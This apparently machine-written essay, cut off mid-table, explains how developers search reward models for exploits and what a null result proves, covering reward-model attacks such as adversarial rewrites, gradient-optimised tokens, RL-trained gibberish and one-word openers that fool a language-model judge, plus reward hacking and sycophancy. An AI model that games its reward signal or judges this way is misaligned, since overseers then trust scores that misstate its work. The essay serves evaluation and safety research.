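# What a failed search for reward model exploits shows about safety

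## What is a reward model exploit, and what does it mean to find none?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to reflect how good people would find the response. Developers build one when they want to improve a language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, receives a score for each and shifts towards whatever scored well. This requires far more scores than people can supply by hand, so the reward model supplies them instead. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets this out as a research programme in which one component learns what the user wants and another learns how to achieve it.

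The weakness of the arrangement is that training pushes the language model towards high scores, and some bad responses score highly. Developers can search for such responses before a training run. When they find none, how much that should reassure them depends on what they were looking for, how they searched, and who decided what counted.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The usual raw material is a set of comparisons. For a prompt $x$, a person reads two responses and prefers one, $y_w$, to the other, $y_\ell$. The reward model $R_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and training sets them so as to minimise

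$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_\ell)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_\ell)\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of the loss. The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. When the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. When the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. When it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

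The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 17 means nothing without something to compare it to. The loss also depends only on responses in the dataset, so the score for a response unlike any the annotators compared is whatever the fitted function happens to return.

The policy is the language model that produces responses, and the starting policy, $\pi_0$, is that model before reinforcement learning begins. Training then looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

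$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $P$ is the distribution of prompts. The left-hand part is the average score. The right-hand part is the KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from the starting policy, and $\beta$ sets the price. To compute the KL divergence, one draws responses from the new policy, takes for each the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, and averages. If the two policies behave identically the result is zero. If the new policy gives each of its responses ten times the probability that the starting policy gave it, the result is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Most implementations used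 such a penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods. It bites hardest when the new policy often produces text that the starting policy would hardly ever have produced.

Even with the penalty, a response that the starting policy almost never gives can become common if its score is high enough. Lambert derives the best policy under this objective, which multiplies the starting policy's probability for each response by $\exp(R_\theta(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

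### What counts as an exploit

The proxy reward is the score the reward model gives a response. The true reward is the score the response deserves by the standard the developers intend. An exploit is a response, or a repeatable kind of response, with high proxy reward and low true reward.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One response is "about ten minutes", and another only repeats the question word for word. If the reward model scores the repetition above the answer, the repetition is an exploit. Bukharin and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, one of the top performers on a public benchmark for reward models, could give high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt.

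"High" and "low" need reference points. Bukharin and colleagues use two criteria. The looser one is met when the reward model and the true reward rank two responses to the same prompt in opposite orders, which can happen by chance if the responses are nearly equal in quality. The stricter one requires a proxy reward above the starting policy's average for the prompt and a true reward more than 1.96 standard deviations below the starting policy's average. (They describe this as the bottom 5%, but if the scores follow a normal distribution, it is nearer the bottom 2.5%.) One attack in their comparison, which swaps words for synonyms, succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts by the looser criterion and on none by the stricter. Anyone who reports that a search found no exploits therefore has to state the criterion, because changing it can change the result.

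The definition excludes some failures, such as a low score for a good response. An undeserved low score may make the policy somewhat worse, but it doesn't draw the policy towards bad responses. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a search for both scores that are too low and scores that are too high. The definition also excludes tampering, where an agent interferes with the code or hardware that computes the reward. Leike and colleagues distinguish this from gaming a reward function. An exploit, as defined here, is gaming, because the reward model runs as built but returns the wrong score.

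Some responses are merely odd. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, it often produced good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Whether heavy formatting makes an answer bad depends on the developers' standard, so two developers could disagree about whether the same response is an exploit.

### Searching and judging

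Random sampling draws responses from a fixed distribution, usually the starting policy. Directed search steers towards exploits by using the reward model's scores or gradients, or the results of past attempts, to decide what to try next. In 2018, Leike and colleagues suggested that developers train agents specifically to find weaknesses in a reward model, and compared these agents to red teams, the groups that organisations employ to attack their own defences.

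Directed searches use different signals to look for exploits. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* uses the reward model's scores. A language model trained on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses, composes text piece by piece while the search favours continuations that the reward model scores highly. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) uses gradients, which show how the score would change with each small change in the input. It targets process reward models, which score reasoning step by step. The search takes flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems and optimises a short run of extra tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to raise the score. In one version of the attack, these extras can be arbitrary vectors, which need not correspond to any text; in another, they must be real tokens. A policy can write only real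 tokens, so the first version may find exploits that a policy could not produce in training.

A third approach trains an attacking policy by reinforcement learning against the reward model. This can find exploits that unsteered search misses. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked one top-ranked reward model both ways. Random strings of tokens never outscored a reference answer, while 97.6% to 100% of responses from trained attacks did.

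A high score only makes a response a candidate exploit. A judge, which can be a person or a program, must then decide whether the response is bad. This is easy in a video game. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The reward assigned by the model rose while the agent's actual game score plummeted, and anyone could read both numbers off the screen.

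Conversation has no built-in score, so a person or another model has to judge the responses. Human readers come closest to the standard developers usually have in mind, but they are slow and expensive. Bukharin and colleagues had four annotators compare 50 pairs of responses for each attack method, without knowing which method had produced which response. A stronger language model can compare many more pairs. The same team used two such models and counted a model's preference only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two responses.

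The remaining option is to define true reward as the score given by a chosen model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this with one large reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell. Within such an experiment the gold score cannot be wrong, which makes measurement clean but leaves out every way in which the gold model itself departs from what people want.

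### Why a search can come back empty

A null result means that a search reports no exploit. The reassuring explanation is that exploits of the kind sought are absent, or so rare that the search was unlikely to find one.

A search may also find nothing because it missed exploits that exist. Bukharin and colleagues tried an attack called StyleAdv, which rewrites responses in styles such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose, on a reward model they had trained themselves. With 50 attempts per prompt, it succeeded on none of the 128 prompts by either criterion. Their own attack, Adv-RM, succeeded on more than 99% of prompts against the same reward model by the looser criterion. A developer who had run only StyleAdv would have found no exploits, even though the reward model had many. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) similarly argues that standard methods for testing reinforcement learning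 agents are very inefficient at detecting rare, catastrophic failures, and so can create "a false sense of safety".

The search may also have produced exploits that the judge missed. Against one large reward model, Adv-RM's success rate was 83% according to human judges and 24% according to the language model Llama 405B. Part of that gap may come from requiring the model judge to give the same verdict whichever response is shown first, and the human and Llama judgments roughly agreed on another reward model. Still, Bukharin and colleagues warn that model judges may also be vulnerable to the exploits and so understate an attack's success. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) gives independent support for this warning. It compares the verdicts of three language models with those of human annotators on over 27,000 pairs of responses. The models preferred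 refusals of sensitive requests more often than people did, and they leaned towards detail and formality in academic advice. If a reward model and its judge share a leaning, both will rate a response that exploits it as acceptable.

A judge can also miss a failure because nobody asked it to check for that failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics and that, although expert testers had remarked that the model "felt off", no evaluation before deployment tracked sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user. Those evaluations checked a finished policy and did not search for exploits in a reward model, but such a search can also miss bad responses that people partly notice if it doesn't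 test for them.

These explanations can all be true at once, of different exploits in the same reward model. They are hard to tell apart in the work of Bukharin and colleagues, who added the exploits that Adv-RM had found to the training data as examples of bad responses, trained a new reward model, and attacked again. After two rounds the attack "is no longer successful", and they stopped. The repairs worked to some extent, since policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. But Adv-RM looks for responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores low, so it can miss any bad response that both score highly, a limitation the team acknowledges. The null result after round two could therefore mean that the reward model had few exploits left, or that its remaining exploits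 fool both models.

### Rare, out of reach, or nonexistent

Even with a perfect judge, a null result could support different claims. The most modest is that exploits are rare under a stated distribution, for example that they make up fewer than one in a thousand of the starting policy's responses to ordinary prompts. This is an average-case claim, so it has no meaning until someone specifies the distribution.

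The strongest claim is that no exploit exists, meaning that no possible input text gets a high score from the reward model despite being low quality. This is a worst-case claim, so a single counterexample refutes it, even one that people are unlikely to find by accident.

Developers mostly want to know whether a particular training run, with its own prompts, penalty and number of steps, could produce a policy that exploits the reward model. A claim that it could not is still a worst-case claim, but over a limited set of policies. The limit matters because an exploit that no training run would ever find does no harm to training. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent in training is not necessarily free to synthesise any input it likes, and has to find a way to bring about an input that exploits the reward model through its own behaviour.

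If the starting policy in the boiled egg example repeats the question once in a billion responses, exploits of this kind are rare under that policy, but they do exist. Training might or might not reach this one, because training shifts the policy toward whatever scores well, and the exploit may not stay rare. Bukharin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the only known reliable way to quantify a reward model's robustness was to train a policy on it and see how long the policy took to start exploiting it. That would leave developers with no known reliable way to quantify robustness before training.

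People can easily take evidence for the modest claim as evidence for a stronger one, especially if they didn't run the search themselves. Leike and colleagues hoped that developers would one day issue "safety certificates", evidence meant to persuade a third party to trust a system. A null result could well end up in such a certificate, where readers may take "we searched and found no exploits" to describe the reward model, when it primarily describes the search.

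A simple case will serve to test the arguments that follow. A developer plans to train a starting policy against a reward model, with a KL penalty. Before training, the developer draws 10,000 prompts independently from the distribution that training will use and samples one response to each from the starting policy, without any steering. A judge checks each response and its proxy reward against a criterion fixed in advance, and marks none as an exploit.

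## How much do exploit-free random samples show?

In the running example, the developer's 10,000 samples turned up no exploit. Write $p$ for the exploit rate, meaning the probability that a prompt from the training distribution, answered by the starting policy, produces an exploit. A single sample misses with probability $1-p$, and because the samples are independent, all $n$ of them miss with probability

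$$(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of responses were exploits, the probability of finding none in 10,000 random samples would be about $2\times10^{-44}$, so the developer can stop worrying about exploits that common. At a rate of one in 1,000, the probability is about 1 in 22,000. At one in 10,000 it is 37%, and at one in 100,000 it is 90%, so the search would usually miss exploits that rare.

### The rule of three

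Most people who report a result like this want a single number. The usual approach is to find the highest exploit rate that would still leave a reasonable chance, conventionally 5%, of drawing no exploits at all. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = -2.996$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so the highest rate is

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied it to surgeons' claims that their keyhole operations had led to no serious complications. None of the published series they checked included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 4 to 120 in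 1,000 operations, depending on the series.

For the running example, the upper bound on the exploit rate is 3 in 10,000. That is low for a single response, but training uses many responses. If the rate were 3 in 10,000, a million training responses would include about 300 exploits, even if training never changed the starting policy.

The 95% describes how often the method works. If the true rate is above the bound, fewer than 5% of such searches will find no exploits. This holds only if the developer fixes the sample size and the criterion in advance and doesn't pick which search to report. Suppose a developer builds 20 reward models, each with an exploit rate of 3 in 10,000, and tests each on 10,000 fresh samples. On average, one model will show no exploits, and if the developer reports only that one, the 95% doesn't apply to the result. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026)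 set a similar condition in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* for tests of whether AI agents can carry out dangerous tasks. Anyone who chooses the sample sizes or the pass rule after seeing responses has to recalculate the error rate.

### What the upper bound leaves open

An upper bound of 3 in 10,000 isn't an estimate of the exploit rate, and it isn't evidence that the rate is lower than the developer already thought. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates this with a medical example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent that radiologists have long used to make scans easier to read causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the known risk of the old one.

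Seeing no reactions in 167 patients doesn't show that the new agent is safer than the old one, or that it is twelve times as dangerous. If the two agents had the same risk, the chance of this result would be 78%.

The developer is in the same position with rare exploits. The upper bound is 30 times too high to support a claim that exploits are rarer than one in 100,000, and the null result would have been 90% likely even at exactly that rate.

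To get a probability for the exploit rate itself, the developer needs a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate seemed before the search. Statisticians have several standard priors that are supposed to add as little information as possible. Winkler and colleagues found that these priors give different results when the sample contains zero events. In the running example, a prior that treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives an average rate of about 1 in 10,000 and a 95% probability that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. With the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, these figures are about 1 in 20,000 and 1.9 in 10,000. Neither prior is very sensible here, since both imply a 50% chance, before the search, that more than half of all responses are exploits.

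Winkler and colleagues recommend building the prior from existing knowledge. In the contrast agent example, a prior centred on the old agent's risk lowers the 95% point from 1.8% to 0.11%. It is less clear what prior a developer should use for a new reward model. Earlier attacks on reward models give good reason to think some exploits exist, but they show little about how often an ordinary starting policy would produce them.

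The upper bound can also mislead when someone uses it as the rate. One of the three statisticians, Smith, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives in an experimental screening programme. Her chance of having the disorder is about 2% if the test's false-positive rate equals the rule-of-three bound, and about 5% if it equals the average under a prior based on expert advice. The bound was meant to be cautious, but using it as the rate made the disease look less likely. A developer who wants to know how many exploits to expect in a training run should likewise use an average rate instead of the bound.

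Veterinary epidemiologists face a similar problem when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method. Investigators pick a "design prevalence", a low rate that the infection would reach or exceed if it were present, and calculate the probability that their survey would miss an infection at that rate. This makes sense for a disease that spreads, because an infected country is unlikely to have just one infected cow for long. Exploits under a fixed starting policy have no comparable minimum rate. A developer can pick one in 1,000 as the design prevalence and be very confident that exploits are less common than that, but can't conclude from this that there are none.

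### Common exploits and rare ones

The likelihood ratio measures how far a null result should shift someone between two particular exploit rates. If the higher rate is $p_1$ and the lower rate is $p_0$, the ratio is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the odds in favour of the higher rate by $\Lambda$ gives the odds after the search, so if $\Lambda$ is near 1, the search barely changes them. Setting $p_0$ to zero compares the higher rate with no exploits at all and reduces $\Lambda$ to the earlier $(1-p_1)^n$. This choice of $p_0$ makes the null result count most against the higher rate.

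If a common exploit has a rate of either one in 1,000 or half that, $\Lambda$ is 0.0067 after 10,000 exploit-free samples. A developer who began with even odds should then give the higher rate a probability of less than 1%. If a rare exploit has a rate of either one in 100,000 or half that, $\Lambda$ is 0.95 after the same number of samples, and the developer should move from 50% to 49%.

| Higher rate $p_1$ | Chance of no exploits in 10,000 samples at that rate | $\Lambda$ against half that rate | Samples needed for $\Lambda = 0.1$ against half that rate |
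|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | below $10^{-40}$ | below $10^{-20}$ | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.0067 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 0.61 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.95 | 460,514 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this ratio to sets of prompts that testers use to draw harmful outputs from language models. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. Kaur compares each harm rate with half that rate and measures the evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. At a 1% rate, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 3.8 bits, which divides the odds by about 14. This is stronger evidence than a run with exactly one harmful output, which provides 2.8 bits. At a 0.001% rate, the clean run provides only 0.004 bits, while the run with one harmful output provides nearly one bit.

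The result for the 1% rate is less surprising than it sounds, because a tester would expect about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts at that rate, and two or three at 0.5%. Seeing only one already suggests the lower rate, and seeing none suggests it more strongly. So a clean run doesn't outweigh evidence of danger here. Kaur points out the reversal, and also that a harmful output testers can reproduce settles whether the model can produce that output at all, which no clean run can do.

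Kaur uses the term "false certification" for when a model with a given harm rate passes the test without producing any harmful output. The probability of this is again $(1-p)^n$. For AdvBench, it is 0.5% at a harm rate of one in 100, but 59% at one in 1,000. Whether a clean run should count as a certificate therefore depends on the harm rate the testers were worried about.

Larger samples help, but the number needed grows in inverse proportion to the rate. To reach a likelihood ratio of $\tau$ when the lower rate is a fraction $r$ of the higher one, testers need roughly

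$$n \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{p_1(1-r)}$$

samples. Kaur supposes that testers can afford at most 100,000 roughly independent trials, and that they want a clean run to at least halve the odds of the higher rate against half that rate. The lowest rate at which this works is about 1.4 in 100,000. For anything rarer, Kaur argues, no feasible sample can certify safety, and developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence.

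That limit assumes a budget of 100,000 trials, and it falls by half if testers compare the higher rate with no harm at all. Reward models may also allow much larger samples. A response with a low score can't be an exploit, so a computer can score millions of responses and pass only the high-scoring ones to the judge. With ten million samples, the limit would be about 1.4 in ten million. This is much lower, but still more than a hundred times the rate of an exploit that the starting policy produces once in a billion responses.

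Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and claims no novelty for it. The paper concerns harmful outputs of language models, so applying it to reward models is an inference. The formulas carry over because they require only independent trials with a yes-or-no result. However, Kaur's testers sample from the model they want to learn about, while the developer samples from the starting policy to learn about the reward model. The exploit rate depends on both the policy and the reward model. Kaur also extends the ratio to adaptive searches, counting each whole campaign as one trial.

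### When 10,000 samples count for fewer

All of this assumes the judge recognises every exploit. If it recognises only a fraction $s$ of them, and never flags a good response, the chance of a null result rises to $(1-sp)^n$ and the upper bound rises to $3/(sn)$. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* uses a fuller version of this formula for medical tests that miss some infections and raise some false alarms. If the judge recognises 30% of exploits, the developer's upper bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000.

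Asking the same judge again is unlikely to help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same language model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

The samples can also repeat each other. Suppose the developer had only 1,000 distinct questions, and had a language model write nine rewordings of each to bring the total to 10,000. If the starting policy produces an exploit in reply to "How long should I boil an egg?", it may well do the same for "What's the right time for boiling an egg?", so the second prompt adds little to the first. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

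$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of samples in each cluster and $\rho$ measures how alike their outcomes are. At $\rho=0$, samples in the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and at $\rho=1$ they always have the same outcome. Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Here $m$ is 10. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the design effect is 9.1, so the 10,000 samples are equivalent to about 1,100 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 3 to about 27 in 10,000. Even if $\rho$ is 0.1, they are equivalent to only about 5,300, and the bound is 5.7 in 10,000.

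Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the rule of three gives a rough approximation, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the exploit rate vary between clusters. For the ten-version example with $\rho$ at 0.9, that model gives an upper bound of about 23 in 10,000, so the approximation is a little too pessimistic. A bigger problem is that the developer can't estimate $\rho$ for exploits from a search that found none, because every outcome is the same. One safe option is to set $\rho$ to 1 and count only the 1,000 distinct questions, which gives a bound of 30 in 10,000.

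Correlations near 0.9 do occur. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of how well language models recommend industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and a model that gets one right tends to get the others right too. The design effect is about 40, so the test is equivalent to roughly 130 independent questions. The correlation was only 0.171 in *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy that gave the same 350 prompts to eight versions of Google's Gemini, but its 8,830 responses were still equivalent to only about 1,716 independent ones. Neither study looked for exploits in reward models, so the figures show only how much clustering can reduce the effective sample size.

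Drawing more responses to each prompt has the same problem. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, ran its models at temperature 0, where a model picks the most probable next token and so gives nearly the same answer every time. Counting each run separately would have raised the sample from 225 to 6,750 without adding much information. A formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) also implies that the samples in one cluster never count as more than $1/\rho$ independent ones, however many there are. At $\rho=0.1$, a thousand responses to a single prompt count as fewer than ten independent ones.

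The running example avoids all this because the developer draws each prompt independently and takes one response to each. Some of the prompts may still look alike. That isn't a problem if the training distribution contains many similar prompts, because the developer wants to know the exploit rate under that distribution.

Readers of a report may not be able to tell which kind of sample it describes. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users.

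### The bound covers only the distribution sampled

The exploit rate depends on which policy writes the responses, even when the reward model is the same. Suppose the reward model that gives a high score to a bare repetition of the user's question has no other exploit. One policy repeats the question once in a billion responses, and another does it 99 times in 100. Ten thousand samples from the first policy have a 99.999% chance of containing no exploit. For ten samples from the second, the probability is $10^{-20}$.

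Kaur gives the general form of this construction, in which all the harmful cases lie in a region that the test distribution hardly ever reaches and the deployment distribution nearly always reaches. The two probabilities can be arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, so a clean sample from the test distribution puts no limit on the rate of harmful cases in deployment unless a further assumption connects the two distributions.

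*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a real training run that reached the bad outcome in this construction. The reward came from a language model that compared each response with a reference solution. The policy collapsed into writing short openers, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no reasoning after them, and the judge consistently rewarded these. Sampling from the policy at that point would have revealed exploits immediately, but samples taken before training might easily have contained none, since a language model asked to solve a problem rarely stops after the word "Solution".

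Prompts can also differ between test and use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers write. The developer in the running example has dealt with this problem by drawing prompts from the training distribution, but the responses can still differ because they were sampled only from the policy as it was before training.

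The developer could connect the two policies by assuming a limit on how much more probable any response can become. If no response is more than $M$ times as probable under the new policy as under the starting policy, the exploit rate can't rise by more than a factor of $M$. With $M=10$, the developer's upper bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 30 in 10,000. Once $M$ is above about 3,300, the bound is more than 100% and rules nothing out. The developer has little reason to expect a small $M$ for exploits, because exploits score highly and training makes high-scoring responses more probable.

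Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this kind of link the "transport assumption". In the tests they analyse, an agent attempts each step of a dangerous task from a prepared starting point. To draw a conclusion about deployment, the testers must assume, without evidence from the test itself, that the agent's chance of success at a step is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before.

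Even if the assumption holds, what the testers can claim depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each step of a four-step task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the testers can claim, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its completed steps, they can make that claim for only 10 attempts. Reinforcement learning resembles the second case because the policy keeps what it has learned from any exploit it finds, so the rate the developer measured at the start no longer applies.

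## Can near misses reveal exploits that no sample contained?

In the running example, the judge labeled each of 10,000 responses as an exploit or not, and it found no exploits. The responses contain information that these labels leave out. Some may have come close to being exploits, and some prompts may have been far more likely than others to produce one.

A developer can measure how close a single response came to being an exploit if the judge grades responses instead of only passing or failing them. Under the stricter criterion of Bukharin and colleagues, for example, a high-scoring response counts as an exploit if its true reward is at least 1.96 standard deviations below average, so one at 1.8 is a near miss. The gap between proxy and true reward is only a rough guide to near misses, because it is also wide for a terrible response with an average score, which training is unlikely to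 favour.

The natural measure for a prompt is the probability that the starting policy answers it with an exploit. Drawing one response per prompt gives almost no information about this probability, because the response will usually be harmless whether the probability is one in 1,000 or one in a trillion.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used such probabilities to forecast failures that a small test had missed. The paper studied finished language models, not reward models. A typical question was whether any of 10,000 attempts to extract dangerous instructions would succeed after 100 similar attempts had failed.

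They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. For a query $x$ with elicitation probability $p_x$, they compute a score

$$\psi_x = -\ln(-\ln p_x)$$

The score can take any value from minus infinity to infinity, so every forecast converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and one in 10,000 has a score of −2.22.

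Next they take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high. If one query in $n$ reaches the score $Q(n)$, the line is

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

where $a$ is negative. Extending the line to a larger $n$ gives the score to expect from the riskiest query in a larger set, and undoing the two logarithms turns that score into a probability.

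The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three families of distributions, whatever the rest of the data look like. In the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share above a given value falls in nearly a straight line as that value rises. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail here by analogy with the regular way a language model's errors shrink as training continues. The analogy motivates the method but is not a proof, and they leave testing how well each family fits to later work.

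An invented example shows how the forecast behaves. Suppose a developer measures the probability of an exploit for each of 1,000 prompts. One prompt in 100 has a probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least $10^{-4}$. Then $-\ln p_x$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a drop of one third. On the straight line, every further tenfold increase in prompts removes another third:

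| Share of prompts | $-\ln p_x$ | Probability of an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

Sampling one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly produce no exploit, but doing the same for a million prompts would produce about one on average, if the trend line holds. So the developer would have a warning that they could not get from the null result alone.

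The forecast is fragile, though. If the figure for the top prompt in 1,000 were about a third as large, the forecast for one in a million would drop from 6.5% to 1.3%, and if it were about three times as large, the forecast would rise to 20%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that fitting only ten points makes their forecasts sensitive to which queries are in the test.

To check the method, they had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most of these experiments, they defined the elicitation probability as the probability that the model would output one fixed harmful sentence. They could calculate this from the model's token probabilities with little compute and no sampling.

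When 900 queries were used to forecast misuse risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. In a broader experiment on the single riskiest query, which covered four models, tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000, 72% were that close. For a developer worried about exploits, the dangerous errors are forecasts that are too low. These made up 34% of forecasts in the broader experiment, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

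Some of the misses were large. The average error in the broader experiment was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average.

A different test was closer to the developer's problem. Jones and colleagues forecast how often a query would push the probability of a revealing keyword past a threshold, when such queries were too rare to expect even one in the test. Their forecasts were off by an average of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline.

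In practice, harmful instructions can take many forms, so the team also ran a smaller experiment with sampled responses. They drew 100 responses to each query, or 500 when fewer than ten queries had produced the behaviour. In three cases out of four, the forecasts were right about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

Without those extra samples, the developer in the running example has no points through which to draw a line. They drew one response to each prompt and found no exploits, so every prompt has an estimated exploit probability of zero, which has no finite score. If the developer already knows an exploit's wording, they can use token probabilities instead. For example, the probability that the starting policy repeats a question word for word is easy to compute for all 10,000 prompts, even if it is one in a billion. This doesn't work for an exploit nobody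 has thought of, because the developer doesn't know which wording to check.

### Estimating a rare probability directly

Instead of extrapolating to larger sets of prompts, a developer could try to estimate a single tiny probability. Importance sampling does this by drawing from a different distribution, $q$, that produces the rare event more often, and then correcting for the difference. For a given prompt, the probability of an exploit under the starting policy $\pi_0$ is

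$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi_0(y)}{q(y)}\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is an exploit}]\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for an exploit and 0 for anything else. Suppose the starting policy repeats the question once in a billion responses, and a modified policy does so once in ten. Each repetition then has a weight of $10^{-9}/10^{-1}$, or $10^{-8}$. A thousand samples from the modified policy would contain about 100 repetitions, and their weights, averaged over all the samples, would come to $10^{-9}$. Random sampling from the starting policy would need billions of responses to give the same answer.

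Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this with a different technique, activation extrapolation. They fed random text from eight sources, such as Python code and Spanish words, to three very small language models with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most probable next one. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but each method could use only about 65,000 for its estimate.

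The two versions of importance sampling shift the inputs towards ones that make the target token more likely. One treats each position in the input separately, while the other accounts for how tokens interact.

Activation extrapolation relies on near misses. Its simplest form measures how far the target token's score fell short of the winning token's score on each input, fits a normal curve to these margins, and uses the curve to estimate the chance that the target token would win. A more elaborate form splits each of the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers from which it computes its scores, into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This second form works if the two parts are independent.

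Wu and Hilton measured error with a loss that is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. These are the averages over the eight sources:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
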